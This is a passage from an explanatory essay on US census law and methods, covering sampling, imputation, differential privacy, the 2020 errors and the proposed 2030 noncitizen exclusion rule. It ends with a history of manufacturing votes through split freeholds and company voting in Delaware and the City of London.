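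New York and its allies argued that leaving a known, unequal undercount in place weakened some people's votes, and an appeals court told the government to justify its refusal to adjust the count. In *Wisconsin v. City of New York* (1996), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the government. It held that the Constitution leaves the manner of the census to Congress, which had delegated that discretion to the Secretary of Commerce, and that Secretary Mosbacher could reasonably put an accurate measure of each state's share of the population ahead of an accurate total. The justices did not decide whether a Secretary could have chosen to adjust the count.

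### The 1999 ruling against sampling

For the 2000 census, the Bureau planned to use sampling from the start. Suppose 600 of a neighbourhood's 1,000 households mailed back their forms. Census takers would visit a random 300 of the other 400 and use the results to estimate how many people lived in the remaining 100. The Bureau would then correct the totals with a survey of 750,000 homes, using the two-list method.

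The Republican-controlled House of Representatives sued to stop the plan, as did residents of several states. In *Department of Commerce v. House of Representatives* (1999), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Census Act forbids using sampling to divide House seats among the states. The Act still allowed sampling for other purposes, such as distributing money. The majority did not decide whether the Constitution also forbids sampling. Justice Antonin Scalia suspected that it does, and argued that a headcount may be less accurate than an estimate but gives the party in power less room to manipulate the result.

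The Bureau ran a smaller survey anyway, in case it could adjust the figures for other uses. In early 2001 the survey pointed to a net undercount of 3.3 million people, but demographic analysis suggested a much lower figure, and the Bureau decided not to adjust. Its statisticians later found that the survey had missed many duplicate records. Their revised estimate was a net *overcount* of 1.3 million, so the adjustment would have added millions of people to a total that was already too high.

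### Imputation and the seat Utah lost

The Bureau did add people to the 2000 totals by imputation, which fills a gap in the records with inferred people. Census takers visited homes that had not returned a form and, if they could not reach anyone, asked neighbours or landlords. At some addresses they still had no answer. A computer then worked through up to three questions about each:

1. Is there a home at this address?
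2. If so, does anyone live there?
3. If so, how many people?

The Bureau filled in the missing answer from the nearest home of the same type, such as a house or a flat, that had also not posted back a form but had answered later. If three people lived in that home, the Bureau added three people at the unresolved address. Statisticians call this hot-deck imputation, a name that goes back to decks of punched cards. The deck is "hot" because the answers come from the census in progress rather than an old one.

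Imputation added about 1.2 million people, or 0.4 percent of the population. It raised North Carolina's total by 0.4 percent and Utah's by 0.2 percent, and that difference was enough to give North Carolina the last House seat. Utah would have won the seat if it had had fewer than 900 more people, and it sued.

In *Utah v. Evans* (2002), Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court's majority that imputation was not the "sampling" that Congress had forbidden. Someone who takes a sample decides in advance to study part of a population and chooses that part to represent the whole. The Census Bureau had tried to reach every household. It used a neighbour's answers only when it could not reach a household, and only to represent that household.

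Breyer found no constitutional problem either. An "actual Enumeration" could include some inference, at least where the Bureau had made every effort to reach people, the inferred share was tiny, and the alternative was a less accurate count. The last point is the strongest part of the opinion, because recording nobody in a house the Bureau knows is occupied is also a guess, and almost certainly a wrong one.

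Four justices did not accept the result. Sandra Day O'Connor, who had written the 1999 opinion, thought using some households to estimate others was sampling. Clarence Thomas, joined by Anthony Kennedy, read "actual Enumeration" as ruling out estimates altogether. Scalia thought Utah had no right to bring the case. In a law review note, *Utah v. Evans*, Dwyer called the method "sampling in disguise".

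O'Connor had a point about the arithmetic, because both methods infer unknown households from known ones. But under the sampling plan, officials would have decided how many homes to skip. Imputation leaves them less to decide, as long as they try to reach every home first.

### Errors in the 2020 count

In 2020 the national total was close to the Bureau's survey estimate, with a net undercount of 0.24 percent that was too small to distinguish from zero. The Bureau estimates that the census missed 18.8 million people, but these omissions were largely offset by 7.2 million records that were duplicates or otherwise wrong and by 10.9 million imputed people. Most of the imputed people were ones whose existence the Bureau had established but whose details it had to fill in.

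The errors did not cancel out in every state. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Undercounts in Six States, Overcounts in Eight* (2022) reports no statistically significant error for the other 36 states or the District of Columbia. The table's figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census*.

| Undercounted | Error | Overcounted | Error |
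|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | −5.04% | Hawaii | +6.79% |
| Tennessee | −4.78% | Delaware | +5.45% |
| Mississippi | −4.11% | Rhode Island | +5.05% |
| Florida | −3.48% | Minnesota | +3.84% |
| Illinois | −1.97% | New York | +3.44% |
| Texas | −1.92% | Utah | +2.59% |
| | | Massachusetts | +2.24% |
| | | Ohio | +1.49% |

O'Hare (2022) points out in *2020 Census State Level Accuracy* that no state had a significant net error in 2010. The pandemic probably explains part of the change by 2020, since it disrupted visits and sent students home from college towns where the Bureau also meant to count them. This kind of overcount can happen without invented residents like those in Minneapolis.

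The census missed a net 3.30 percent of Black residents, 4.99 percent of Hispanic residents and 5.64 percent of Native Americans on reservations. It overcounted non-Hispanic white residents by 1.64 percent and Asian residents by 2.62 percent. The Black undercount was smaller than in 1990, but the gap between the Black and white rates grew from 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points. The gap matters more than the Black undercount alone because seats and funds depend on population shares.

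The two-list method can underestimate how many young children the census misses. The survey estimate of the net undercount of children under five was 2.8 percent, while the estimate from demographic analysis, which draws on birth records, was 5.4 percent. Parents who leave a baby off the census form may well leave the child out of the survey interview too.

Under the 1999 ruling, none of these estimates can change how many seats a state gets. Bureau officials stressed this when they released the survey results, according to WPLN, a Nashville radio station.

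### Noise added to protect privacy

The Bureau also changes its published figures on purpose, because federal law forbids it to release data that would identify a respondent. A table for a single block can identify someone. If a block has only one resident over 80, anyone who knows her can look up her race. Someone can also combine many tables to reconstruct individual records, then match them to commercial databases that contain names.

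In earlier censuses, the Bureau hid people's identities by swapping some households between blocks. In 2020 it used differential privacy instead. A computer adds a random number, usually close to zero, to each count, so a block with 30 residents might appear with 28 or 33. It then removes negative numbers and makes the figures for small areas add up to those for larger ones.

The method comes with a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one person:

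probability of a published result with the person's record ≤ e^ε × probability of the same result without it

When ε is 0.1, including someone's record can make any result at most about 10.5 percent more likely, so anyone who sees the result learns very little about that person. A larger ε means less noise and weaker protection. In June 2021, after users complained that earlier test data were too inaccurate, the Bureau set ε at 19.61 for the data that states use to draw districts. It used a slightly looser version of this definition. An ε that large gives a very weak guarantee for all the tables together, although each figure uses only part of the total ε.

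Noise matters most in small places. Suppose 1,000 blocks each have 30 people and a typical error of three people, or 10 percent. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the total of 30,000 is 3 × √1,000, or about 95 people, which is 0.3 percent. Critics say the noise and the corrections that follow it systematically lower rural counts and raise urban ones.

The Bureau added no noise to the state totals. A total of several million reveals practically nothing about any one resident, so noise would have protected nobody. But even a little noise could have moved Minnesota's eighth seat to New York, because Minnesota kept it by 26 people.

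### The Florida lawsuit

In September 2025 two Republican groups in Florida and their presidents sued the government over the 2020 census, and Representative Byron Donalds joined them in November. They wanted the Bureau to produce a new 2020 report without differential privacy or group-quarters imputation. When the pandemic left thousands of group quarters, such as nursing homes and student dormitories, without a population count, a Bureau team had imputed the missing counts by using figures from similar buildings to estimate how many people lived in each.

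*Plaintiffs motion for summary judgment* (2025) called both methods illegal sampling and argued that Florida would have gained two more seats without them. The plaintiffs' own evidence relied on sampling. They cited the Bureau's estimate, from a sample survey, that it had undercounted Florida by 3.48 percent, and the American Redistricting Project's calculation of the seats each state would get if the totals matched that survey.

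Neither method can account for the 3.48 percent. A retirees' group and two students, who joined the case to defend the census, pointed out in *Intervenor defendants opposition to plaintiffs motion for summary judgment* (2025) that the Bureau did not apply differential privacy to the state totals. The survey covers only people in households, so its figure for Florida does not measure errors in dormitories or nursing homes.

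The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Opinion & Order* (2026), issued on 3 February, dismissed the case without needing to decide any of this. The plaintiffs had four years to sue and missed the deadline by about a month. They then filed another complaint, which dropped the challenge to differential privacy and attacked every kind of imputation used in 2020. But imputation only adds people, so removing it would lower Florida's count. The state could gain seats only if other states lost proportionally more.

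The court dismissed the new complaint on 7 July. Democracy Docket's *Court blocks right-wing effort to rig Census count* reports that the majority ruled that the suit was filed too late and that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of harm that would let them sue. The outlet's founder also leads the law firm that represents the retirees and students.

The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court. The Trump administration opposed the appeal, arguing in the Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* that Utah v. Evans had already upheld limited imputation. The justices were due to consider the appeal, *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026), on 13 November, and had not ruled by late that month, according to the docket. By then the case no longer threatened differential privacy. A federal court had rejected Alabama's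 challenge to differential privacy in 2021.

### Choosing the method before the result

Mosbacher and Scalia both feared that whoever chose the statistical model could choose the winners. Officials still have some of that power in a headcount, because they decide how much to spend on advertising, how often to visit a household that hasn't responded and when to stop. In October 2020 the first Trump administration asked the Supreme Court to let it end the count early, and the Court agreed. Leaving an error uncorrected also favours someone, as it favoured Minnesota over Texas in 2020.

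One answer is to publish the method before the count, when nobody knows which state a close result will favor. This would prevent officials from trying several models and keeping the one they like. It would not make the choice neutral, because the census misses the same kinds of people every time. In the 1990s, both parties could predict that an adjustment would add more people to the cities, and each took its position accordingly.

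A binding method would also have to be accurate. If Congress had ordered the Bureau to apply the 2000 survey regardless of the results, the Bureau would have added 3.3 million people before it discovered the duplicates. An exception for obvious errors would avoid this, but someone who already knew the results would have to decide which errors were obvious.

A method written in advance also cannot cover everything that goes wrong. The Bureau developed its group-quarters method in February 2021, after it had finished collecting data. Under the original plan, it would have recorded nobody in nursing homes that were probably full. The Bureau described the new method publicly in March and April, too late for anyone outside to object before it published the state totals on 26 April.

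## Noncitizens and the proposed rule for the 2030 census

Before 1970, the Census Bureau had included federal staff serving overseas in only one apportionment, in 1900. During the Vietnam War, it began assigning soldiers abroad to the state each had declared on joining up. In 1990 it added overseas federal staff to the totals for their home states, and Massachusetts lost a House seat to Washington State as a result. Massachusetts sued, arguing that the Constitution requires people to be "in" a state to be counted there, and that people abroad were not.

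In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court sided with the Bureau. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that usual residence can include "some element of allegiance or enduring tie to a place", so a soldier in Germany could still be counted in Ohio. She called the Bureau's choice "consonant with, though not dictated by" the Constitution, which suggests that the Bureau could have left the soldier out.

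On 10 September 2026 the Bureau proposed a draft rule for the 2030 census that would use allegiance as a reason to exclude people from the apportionment base. The rule would exclude everyone who has neither citizenship nor lawful permanent residence (a green card).

### Two attempts in Trump's first term

In 2018 the first Trump administration announced that the 2020 census would ask whether each person was a citizen. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution allows such a question. The State of Florida's *Petition for Rulemaking to the Census Bureau, U.S Department of Commerce* notes that every census but one from 1820 to 2000 asked at least part of the population about citizenship. But the Court also ruled, by five to four, that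 Ross's stated reason was "contrived", and the administration dropped the question.

A Republican redistricting expert, who died before the ruling, had seen another use for the answers. He had argued that drawing districts by the number of adult citizens would help Republicans and non-Hispanic white voters (Schneider, 2026, *Millions wouldn’t be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn’t be gathered*).

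In July 2020 President Trump signed a memorandum to exclude unauthorised immigrants from the apportionment base. The Supreme Court declined to rule on it that December because nobody knew how many people the administration could identify and exclude. The pandemic delayed the state totals until after Trump left office, and the Biden administration dropped the plan, according to Roll Call's *Census overhaul proposed by Trump administration could reshape Congress*.

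In August 2025, Trump announced that he had told the Commerce Department to start work on a new census. The following February, Axios' *Trump officials push citizenship question in test survey for 2030 census* (2026) reported that officials planned to include a citizenship question in a test survey.

### What the Bureau proposed

The 2020 memorandum covered only unauthorised immigrants. The 2026 proposal would also exclude foreign students, workers on temporary visas, and refugees and people with asylum who do not yet have green cards. The Bureau's reason, as quoted by MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, is that their status is "less durable and indefinite in length" than permanent residence. Common Dreams reports that the rule would use each person's status on 1 April 2030, so a refugee who received a green card on 2 April would be left out of her state's total until the 2040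 census.

The Bureau would also replace its test of usual residence, which is where a person lives and sleeps most of the time. *The proposal* (2026), by Hands Off Our Census, a campaign against the rule, quotes the new definition as the residence where a person has "lawfully spent the greatest number of days" between 3 January and 1 April. Tax records should confirm the address. An unauthorised immigrant would have no lawful days and so no usual residence in the United States. A foreign student with a valid visa would have lawful days, but the requirement for a green card would still exclude her.

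In 2030 this period lasts 89 days. Suppose a retired couple live in Michigan but spend 1 January to 15 March in Florida. They would spend 72 days of the period in Florida and 17 in Michigan, so they would count as Floridians despite living in Michigan for more than nine months of the year. Their tax returns would probably give their Michigan address.

| Person on census day | In the 2020 base? | In the proposed base? |
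|---|---|---|
| Green-card holder | Yes | Yes |
| Refugee without a green card | Yes | No |
| Engineer on a temporary work visa | Yes | No |
| Unauthorised immigrant with a citizen child | Yes, both | Only the child |
| Michigan retiree who winters in Florida | Yes, in Michigan | Yes, in Florida by days but perhaps in Michigan by tax records |
| Tourist | No | No |

The Bureau is considering asking about legal status on the census form to identify people without green cards, and it invited comments on the idea.

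The Bureau also proposed to stop asking about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Every census since 1790 has recorded race, but the Bureau now wants a "colorblind" count and calls race immaterial to the division of seats. The seat formula does not use race, but courts and states use the data to judge whether a district map weakens minority votes. Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Defend “Clear Meaning of the Constitution” From Proposed Census Change* (2026) quotes the Bureau's admission that the proposal "deteriorates the accuracy" of poverty, unemployment and cancer rates, because the Bureau uses census data to design and adjust other surveys. Without race on the form, the Bureau would also struggle to tell whether it was still missing Black residents more often than white ones.

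### The argument from allegiance

The Constitution requires a count of the persons "in each State", but the census leaves out tourists who are there on census day and includes soldiers stationed overseas, a practice that hardly anyone disputes. The Bureau argues that something other than physical presence must therefore decide who is counted. It says the choice falls within the "virtually unlimited" discretion over the census that the Supreme Court recognised in *Wisconsin v. City of New York*.

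The Bureau then argues that the founders understood "persons" to mean inhabitants, and that unauthorised immigrants are not "true inhabitants" or "members of the body politic" because they lack sufficient ties and allegiance to the country. The Bureau would require "durable permission from the sovereign to settle", a phrase House Oversight Democrats (2026) quote in their letter opposing the proposal.

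State of Missouri's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in January to force the Bureau to exclude the same groups, develops the argument further. Missouri contends that a state's population is the people domiciled there, meaning those who have made it their permanent home. Domicile requires an intention to stay indefinitely, and Missouri argues that someone the government can deport cannot lawfully form that intention. It relies on *Wong Kim Ark* (1898), in which the Supreme Court described immigrants as having a permanent domicile "so long as they are permitted by the United States to reside here". It adds that Congress admits foreign students on condition that they keep a home abroad. The Bureau agreed to consider the arguments from such lawsuits, though "without necessarily endorsing" them.

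Missouri also argues that the drafters of the Fourteenth Amendment counted immigrants because they expected them to become citizens soon. Senator John Sherman said in 1866 that nearly all the men who came were naturalised within five years. Congress did not bar any group of immigrants until 1875, so the drafters had no reason to think about people who had entered illegally. This is Missouri's best point, because a rule written when almost any newcomer could stay and most could soon vote does not obviously settle how to treat someone who is not allowed to stay or vote.

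The complaint is less convincing when it accuses California and New York of inflating their populations by "harboring" unauthorised immigrants. Gouverneur Morris made a similar charge against the slave states in 1787, but slaveholders bought people and brought them in by force. California can be more welcoming but cannot force anyone to come, and most people who come are looking for work or joining family.

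### The argument from "persons"

Opponents answer that the Constitution already specifies who must be counted. The Fourteenth Amendment requires counting "the whole number of persons in each State" and excludes only "Indians not taxed". In a letter signed by 153 members of Congress, House Oversight Democrats argue that lawmakers who wanted to exclude another group could have named it. They also point out that a federal statute uses the same "whole number of persons" phrase for the totals the president must send to Congress. If they are right about the statute, the Bureau could not exclude anyone without a new law, even if the Constitution allowed it.

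The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) notes that the drafters of the Fourteenth Amendment considered counting only citizens and rejected the idea, and that Congress has repeatedly turned down similar proposals over the past century. In 2024, the House passed a bill to exclude noncitizens, but it did not become law.

Both sides quote the opinion in a 1980 case brought by the Federation for American Immigration Reform. The judges wrote that unauthorised immigrants "are clearly 'persons'", which helps the Bureau's opponents, and that the framers had no concept of an illegal alien, which helps Missouri. They dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so neither remark binds a later court.

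The older history is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's reading. The three-fifths clause called enslaved people "other Persons", although their states excluded them from the body politic, and the Fourteenth Amendment kept the word "persons". Immigrants also did not have to be on their way to citizenship to be counted. The census included Chinese immigrants, as John Rankin of Mississippi complained, even though they could not naturalise until 1943. Congress restricted immigration in 1882 and again in 1924 without changing the apportionment base. This history refutes Missouri's claim about naturalisation, at least for people living in the country lawfully. It is weaker evidence about people who entered illegally, because most of the Chinese residents counted in the census had broken no immigration law.

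*Franklin* gives the Bureau little support either. O'Connor wrote of allegiance or an enduring tie to a place, whereas the Bureau asks for both, and to the United States rather than to a particular state. An engineer from India who has rented the same flat in Omaha for six years has a tie to Nebraska, whatever her loyalties. The ACLU says the rule would exclude homeowners who have lived in the country for decades, pay taxes and are married to citizens. The overseas staff in *Franklin* also needed a special rule because they were living outside every state, whereas the engineer lives in one. Missouri compares residents like her to tourists, but tourists have homes elsewhere to return to.

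Even if allegiance were the right test, a green card would be a poor measure of it. Green card holders are still citizens of other countries and have sworn no oath to the United States. MALDEF argues that refugees and people with asylum are just as likely as green card holders to stay permanently, and the law requires refugees to apply for permanent residence after a year. The Bureau seems to have recognized the problem, since it asked for comments on other statuses that might be "materially similar" to a green card.

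Another argument based on allegiance recently failed. Florida's petition asked the Bureau to exclude American-born children of unauthorised or temporary immigrants as well, arguing that they do not owe the country complete allegiance. Terry Ao Minnis of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice – AAJC told Talking Points Memo (*Trump Admin Officially Moves to Reshape National Political Power With New Changes*) that the Supreme Court's recent ruling on birthright citizenship also undercuts the Bureau's reliance on allegiance.

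A test based on immigration status would also let the federal government change the apportionment base without altering a census form. An administration could lower the totals of the states where green card applicants live by slowing approvals in the year before April 2030. Edmund Randolph's remedy for self-interested states, a national census, would not prevent this, because the party that controls the national government also has an interest in the result.

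Missouri and the Bureau disagree about how much choice the government has. Missouri argues that the Constitution forbids counting these immigrants. The Bureau stresses its discretion, which would also let a later administration count them again. According to the National Academies, past residence rules were only internal guidelines. Anand, Jarosz and Dick (2026), in *Why Seemingly Arcane Process Changes to the Decennial Census Would be Catastrophic*, note that the Bureau now wants to put its residence rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. A later administration could still reverse them, but only through another public rulemaking.

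### Finding out who has a green card

The Bureau would have to establish the immigration status of every resident. It probably could not use a sample survey to estimate the number of noncitizens without green cards and subtract that number, because the Supreme Court's 1999 ruling bars sampling for dividing House seats among the states. It would therefore probably have to ask people their status or search government records.

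Asking about citizenship could drive people away from the census. In 2018 the Bureau's chief scientist warned that a citizenship question would cause "major potential quality and cost disruptions". An immigrant who is afraid to answer may leave the whole form blank, so the census would miss the citizens in the household too. House Oversight Democrats suspect that the prospect of the question did harm in 2020, even though it never appeared on the form. The net undercount of Hispanic residents rose from about 1.5 percent in 2010 to 4.99 percent in 2020, but the pandemic and the early end of the count must explain part of that. A question about legal status might be worse. Thomas Saenz, MALDEF's president, points out that it would have to separate green-card holders from all other immigrants, and the Bureau has never tested such a question.

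Using government records to determine status would not frighten people in the same way, but the ACLU objects that the Bureau has neither explained nor tested how it would do this. It is also unclear what status the Bureau would assign to the millions of people it imputes.

Six former Bureau directors and acting directors, who between them served under presidents of both parties, wrote to oppose the whole proposal. Their letter, The Census Project's *Proposed & Untested Changes to 2030 Census Residence Rule Risk the Accuracy* (2026), focuses on whether the new residence test would work. They think people can say where they usually live, but will get confused when the place where they spent the most days differs from the address on their tax return, as it often will for students and people with winter homes.

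Tax records also leave out many people, especially children. The address on a return may be a post office box or the preparer's office. Taxpayers with extensions can file as late as October, but the Bureau has to deliver the state totals by 31 December. In a simulation using 2020 data, 3.7 million returns covering 5.2 million people, about 1.6 percent of the population, arrived too late to use. The former directors would still use tax records, as the Bureau did in 2020, but as one source among several. If a record conflicted with someone's census form, they would have the Bureau look into the discrepancy rather than reject the form.

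Treasury officials also had doubts about the plan. Commerce officials overrode them, according to a draft document described in Talking Points Memo's *Former Census Directors Issue Rare Rebuke of Controversial Rule* (2026).

### How many seats would move

In 2025 Justice Brett Kavanaugh put the number of people in the country illegally at 15 million or more. With about 760,000 people per House seat, that is nearly 20 seats' worth of people. Removing them would move far fewer seats than that, because seats depend on each state's share of the total:

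new share = old share × (1 − fraction excluded in the state) ÷ (1 − fraction excluded nationally)

Suppose the Bureau excludes 5 percent of the national population but 7 percent of the population of a state with 52 seats. The state's share of the counted population falls by 2.1 percent, so it loses about one seat. If the Bureau excluded 5 percent of the population in every state, no state would gain or lose a seat.

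The Pew Research Center estimated in 2020 that leaving out unauthorised immigrants would shift three House seats, with California, Florida and Texas each getting one fewer and Alabama, Minnesota and Ohio each getting one more. A study in *PNAS Nexus* (2025) found that, since 1980, the exclusion would have had a roughly neutral effect on control of the House and on the Electoral College. Pew's estimate helps to explain this, because California and Minnesota voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election and the other four states voted Republican, so each party would have lost as many electoral votes as it gained.

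Roll Call points out that neither estimate covers immigrants who are in the country legally but temporarily, whom the 2026 proposal would also exclude. Both estimates also predate the winter residence test, which would probably move retirees from northern states' totals to southern states' totals. The estimates cover only how seats are divided among states. The redistricting expert's strategy concerned district lines within states, where a party could gain even if no state lost a seat.

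Florida asked for the exclusion although Pew expected the state to lose a seat as a result. Like the Bihar legislators who voted to extend India's freeze, Florida's leaders supported a rule that their party favoured but that might hurt their state. In its petition, Florida also asked the Bureau to abandon the statistical methods it blames for its undercount, so the state may have hoped to gain overall.

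Missouri says it would have gained a ninth seat in 2020 if the Bureau had counted only citizens and green-card holders. The state had about 6.15 million people and eight seats, which gave it a priority value of about 725,000 for a ninth, 5 percent below the value that won Minnesota the last seat. By a rough calculation, the Bureau would have had to exclude some 16 million people from the other states to close that gap, even if it excluded nobody in Missouri. Estimates of the unauthorised population vary widely, and Missouri's claim could be right only if one of the higher estimates is.

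### Comments and lawsuits

Missouri dropped its suit after seeing the proposal. Schneider (2026) reports in *Missouri drops lawsuit after Trump administration unveils proposal to cut unauthorized immigrants* that the Commerce Department had asked the judge over the summer to pause the case because a rule change was coming. The judge dismissed the case without prejudice in September, so Missouri can sue again if the Bureau changes its mind.

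The Bureau extended the comment deadline from 13 October to 2 November. It received nearly 150,000 comments, most of them opposed to the rule, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). As with the comments about prisoners before 2020, the total is weak evidence of public opinion. Forty-five House Republicans wrote in support. Twenty-six senators, including one Republican, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, asked the Bureau to withdraw the rule. Twenty-six state attorneys general also sent comments.

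By early December the Bureau had not issued a final rule. Letitia James, New York's attorney general, has said her office is exploring its legal options, but courts will normally hear a challenge only once a rule is final. The Bureau has less time to decide what the census form will ask than to finish the rule, because the Commerce Secretary must by law tell Congress which subjects the 2030 census will cover by 1 April 2027, and submit the exact questions a year later.

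## Votes made by splitting land, forming companies and moving people in

Padding a census wins a place more seats, but choosing who fills them takes voters. Where the law gives a vote to people who own land or live in a district, someone with enough money can create voters by giving people land or paying to house them there. British landowners created voters by dividing up their estates from at least the 1620s. Company owners have voted through their companies in Delaware. In 1984, a religious commune in Oregon bused in thousands of homeless people before a county election. Officials looking for invented names would have found little in any of these places, because the landholders, companies and homeless people all existed.

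### Splitting freeholds

From the fifteenth century, an Englishman could vote for a county's members of Parliament if he had a freehold there (land he owned rather than rented) worth at least 40 shillings (£2) a year. In practice he did not have to live in the county. A man whose estate brought in £100 a year had one vote. If he divided it into fifty parcels worth £2 a year each, kept one and put the rest in the names of servants and friends, he could control fifty votes. Voters declared their choice in public, so he could check that they had obeyed him. In the eighteenth century, these nominees typically received the land just before an election and signed it back straight afterwards.

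People called these "faggot votes". A faggot was a bundle of firewood, and the word had also come to mean a man listed on a military roll only to make up the numbers.

The Parliamentary Elections Act 1695, printed in Statutes of the Realm as *An Act for the further regulating Elections of Members*, banned splitting property to create votes. It voided any transfer of property made "in order to multiply Voices" and allowed only one vote for each "House or Tenement". A trustee or mortgage lender could vote only if he actually possessed the property or received its income. Candidates could make a county voter swear that he owned a 40-shilling freehold and had not already voted.

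The ban on transfers depended on the owner's motive. A landowner who gave his nephew a field in the month before an election could say he was providing for his family, and the nephew could truthfully swear that he owned it. To cancel the transfer, an opponent had to prove a private understanding that both men wanted to hide.

Parliament soon passed another law against fraudulent transfers in the counties, and then *An Act to explain a clause in an Act* (1713), which clarified how to value a 40-shilling freehold. Ireland got its own law in 1715, which the Ulster Historical Foundation lists as *2 Geo. I, c. 19*. In an 1823 debate recorded in Hansard, Colonel Trench still called splitting land to create votes one of Ireland's great evils. He was supporting a bill to take the vote from joint tenants whose individual shares were worth less than 40 shillings. Another member, Mr Martin, objected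 that most of the small freeholders and joint tenants were Catholics, who would lose what influence they had.

### Weymouth, 1812

The 40-shilling minimum limited how many votes an owner could get from an estate, but the borough of Weymouth and Melcombe Regis, on the Dorset coast, gave votes to people with freeholds in the town and apparently accepted shares of any size. Six candidates stood for its four seats in October 1812, and the poll lasted from the 10th to the 27th.

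A House of Commons committee investigated, and its report appears in Hansard for February 1813. The committee found "gross abuses" by people who voted on the strength of nominal rents from freeholds "split and divided into the most minute fractional parts". Its chairman, Alderman Atkins, said that a 1,400th of a 68th of a fifth of a charge of two shillings and sixpence had been enough for a vote. Two shillings and sixpence is 30 pence, so the share was worth:

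30 ÷ (1,400 × 68 × 5) = 0.000063 pence

Almost 16,000 voters with shares that size could have qualified on a single penny.

The owners divided the freeholds through wills, some of them fictitious. They may have chosen wills because the 1695 Act cancelled "Conveyances" and did not mention inheritance. The Act's limit of one vote per property should still have stopped most of the splitting, but enforcing it fell to the mayor, William Weston, who ran the poll. Three voters complained in a petition, printed in Hansard's *Weymouth and Melcombe Regis Election*, that he had accepted illegal votes for three of the winners. They also said that from the thirteenth day he made the two sides vote in turn, and kept one side waiting while the other's agents went to find more voters. These are one side's allegations, but they show how much an election law depended on the official applying it.

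The committee unseated three of the four winners for "treating", or giving voters food and drink. It unseated no one for splitting freeholds, a practice it said only new legislation could effectively stop.

Parliament passed stronger bans on splitting property to create votes, for boroughs in 1867 and for counties in 1884, but people already on the register kept their votes for life. The practice lost its purpose in 1918, when Parliament gave the vote to almost all men regardless of property.

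### Thirty-one companies in Newark, Delaware

A landowner who used nominees had to trust them or watch them vote, but a company's owner can cast its vote personally. According to the League of Women Voters of Delaware's *LLC Voting Position Paper* (2019), Delaware lets towns set their own rules for local voting, and many town charters allow any "person" to vote in a referendum. Some towns have read "person" to include a limited liability company (LLC), a common legal form for small businesses and property holdings.

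In June 2018, Newark held a referendum on $28 million of capital spending. According to *Only person with ‘heartbeat,’ not companies, should vote in Newark elections* (2019), a property manager who controlled 31 LLCs that owned 31 parcels of land in the city reportedly voted 31 times.

Non-resident votes did not change the outcome of any of the four questions. The closest passed by 1,471 votes to 702 in the official results (City of Newark, 2018), and non-residents cast only about 117 votes on each question. On the fourth question, however, non-residents voted no by 67 to 50, while all six of the city's districts voted yes. One person's 31 votes could have changed the result of a closer referendum.

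Councilwoman Jennifer Wallace called the arrangement "fundamentally undemocratic". In March 2019 the council asked the state legislature to change the city's charter to bar companies from voting and limit each person to one ballot. *Newark asks state to eliminate LLC voting rights from city charter* (2019) notes that the proposal still let non-resident property owners vote. The manager with 31 parcels would have had one vote at most, but could still have transferred the other 30 parcels to friends, as British landowners did. The manager could not have checked how those friends voted in a secret ballot, but close relatives or business partners might have been reliable enough.

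### Seaford's proposal

The city council of Seaford, a city of about 8,000 people in southern Delaware, approved a proposal on 11 April 2023 to let companies vote in its regular elections, according to The Well News' *Will Businesses Get the Right to Vote in Seaford, Delaware?* CBS News reports that Mayor David Genshaw cast the deciding vote. He argued that business owners who had invested in the city deserved a say. At least four Delaware towns already let companies and trusts vote in municipal elections, according to iNFOnews' *Delaware House approves bill allowing business entities to vote*.

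The news site Delaware Online, as cited by CBS News, reported that 234 companies, trusts and other entities could have gained a vote. Bloomberg Law's *Businesses to Become Voters in Delaware Town's Economic Proposal* reports that 340 residents had voted in that April's election. If all 234 entities had also voted, they would have cast 41 percent of the ballots.

Fox News, as quoted by The New American, reported that the plan would give each entity one vote however many properties it owned. Each entity would also have to name all its ultimate owners, so that officials could compare those names with voter registration lists. The one-vote limit would not have stopped the Newark manager, whose parcels belonged to 31 different companies. To stop that, officials would also have needed to compare the companies' owners with one another.

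Common Cause, a group that campaigns on voting rights, told CoastTV that out-of-town owners would vote both at home and in Seaford. The Delaware Voting Rights Coalition objected that only businesses that owned their premises would get a vote, although the council's decisions affect businesses that rent just as much. This is a strong objection to Genshaw's argument, because a shopkeeper who rents may have invested years of work and most of their savings in the city.

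The state House passed the bill by 35 votes to 6, Fox News reported, but it ended in a Senate committee, according to the record of Delaware General Assembly's *House Substitute 1 for House Bill 121* (2023). A competing bill, Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 189* (2023), would have barred companies from voting in any Delaware town. It got out of committee in March 2024 but did not become law either.

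### A fixed scale in the City of London

The City of London, the financial district at the centre of the capital, elects its own local government and gives businesses votes according to the size of their workforce. Under the City of London (Ward Elections) Act 2002, a business with premises there can appoint one voter if it has up to nine workers. A larger business can appoint one voter for every five workers up to fifty workers, and one more for every fifty workers beyond that.

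| Workers | Voters the business can appoint |
|---|---|
| 9 | 1 |
| 50 | 10 |
| 500 | 19 |
| 5,000 | 109 |

This scale keeps the largest banks from dominating but rewards firms for splitting. A firm with 500 workers can appoint 19 voters, while ten firms with 50 workers each can appoint 100 in total. However, each firm would need its own premises in the City, and the people it appointed would normally need to have worked there for a year. Few businesses are likely to pay for this to gain extra votes in a ward election. A more serious weakness is that the employer decides which workers get a vote, although the ballot is secret.

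The City has had less success where it did not require a real connection with the place. Members of its livery companies, the old trade guilds, elect its sheriffs. Richard Causton, an MP who belonged to one himself, told the House of Commons in 1888 that anyone with £12 could buy a vote. He proposed limiting the vote to men with business in the City, but the House rejected the idea.

### Busing voters into Wasco County

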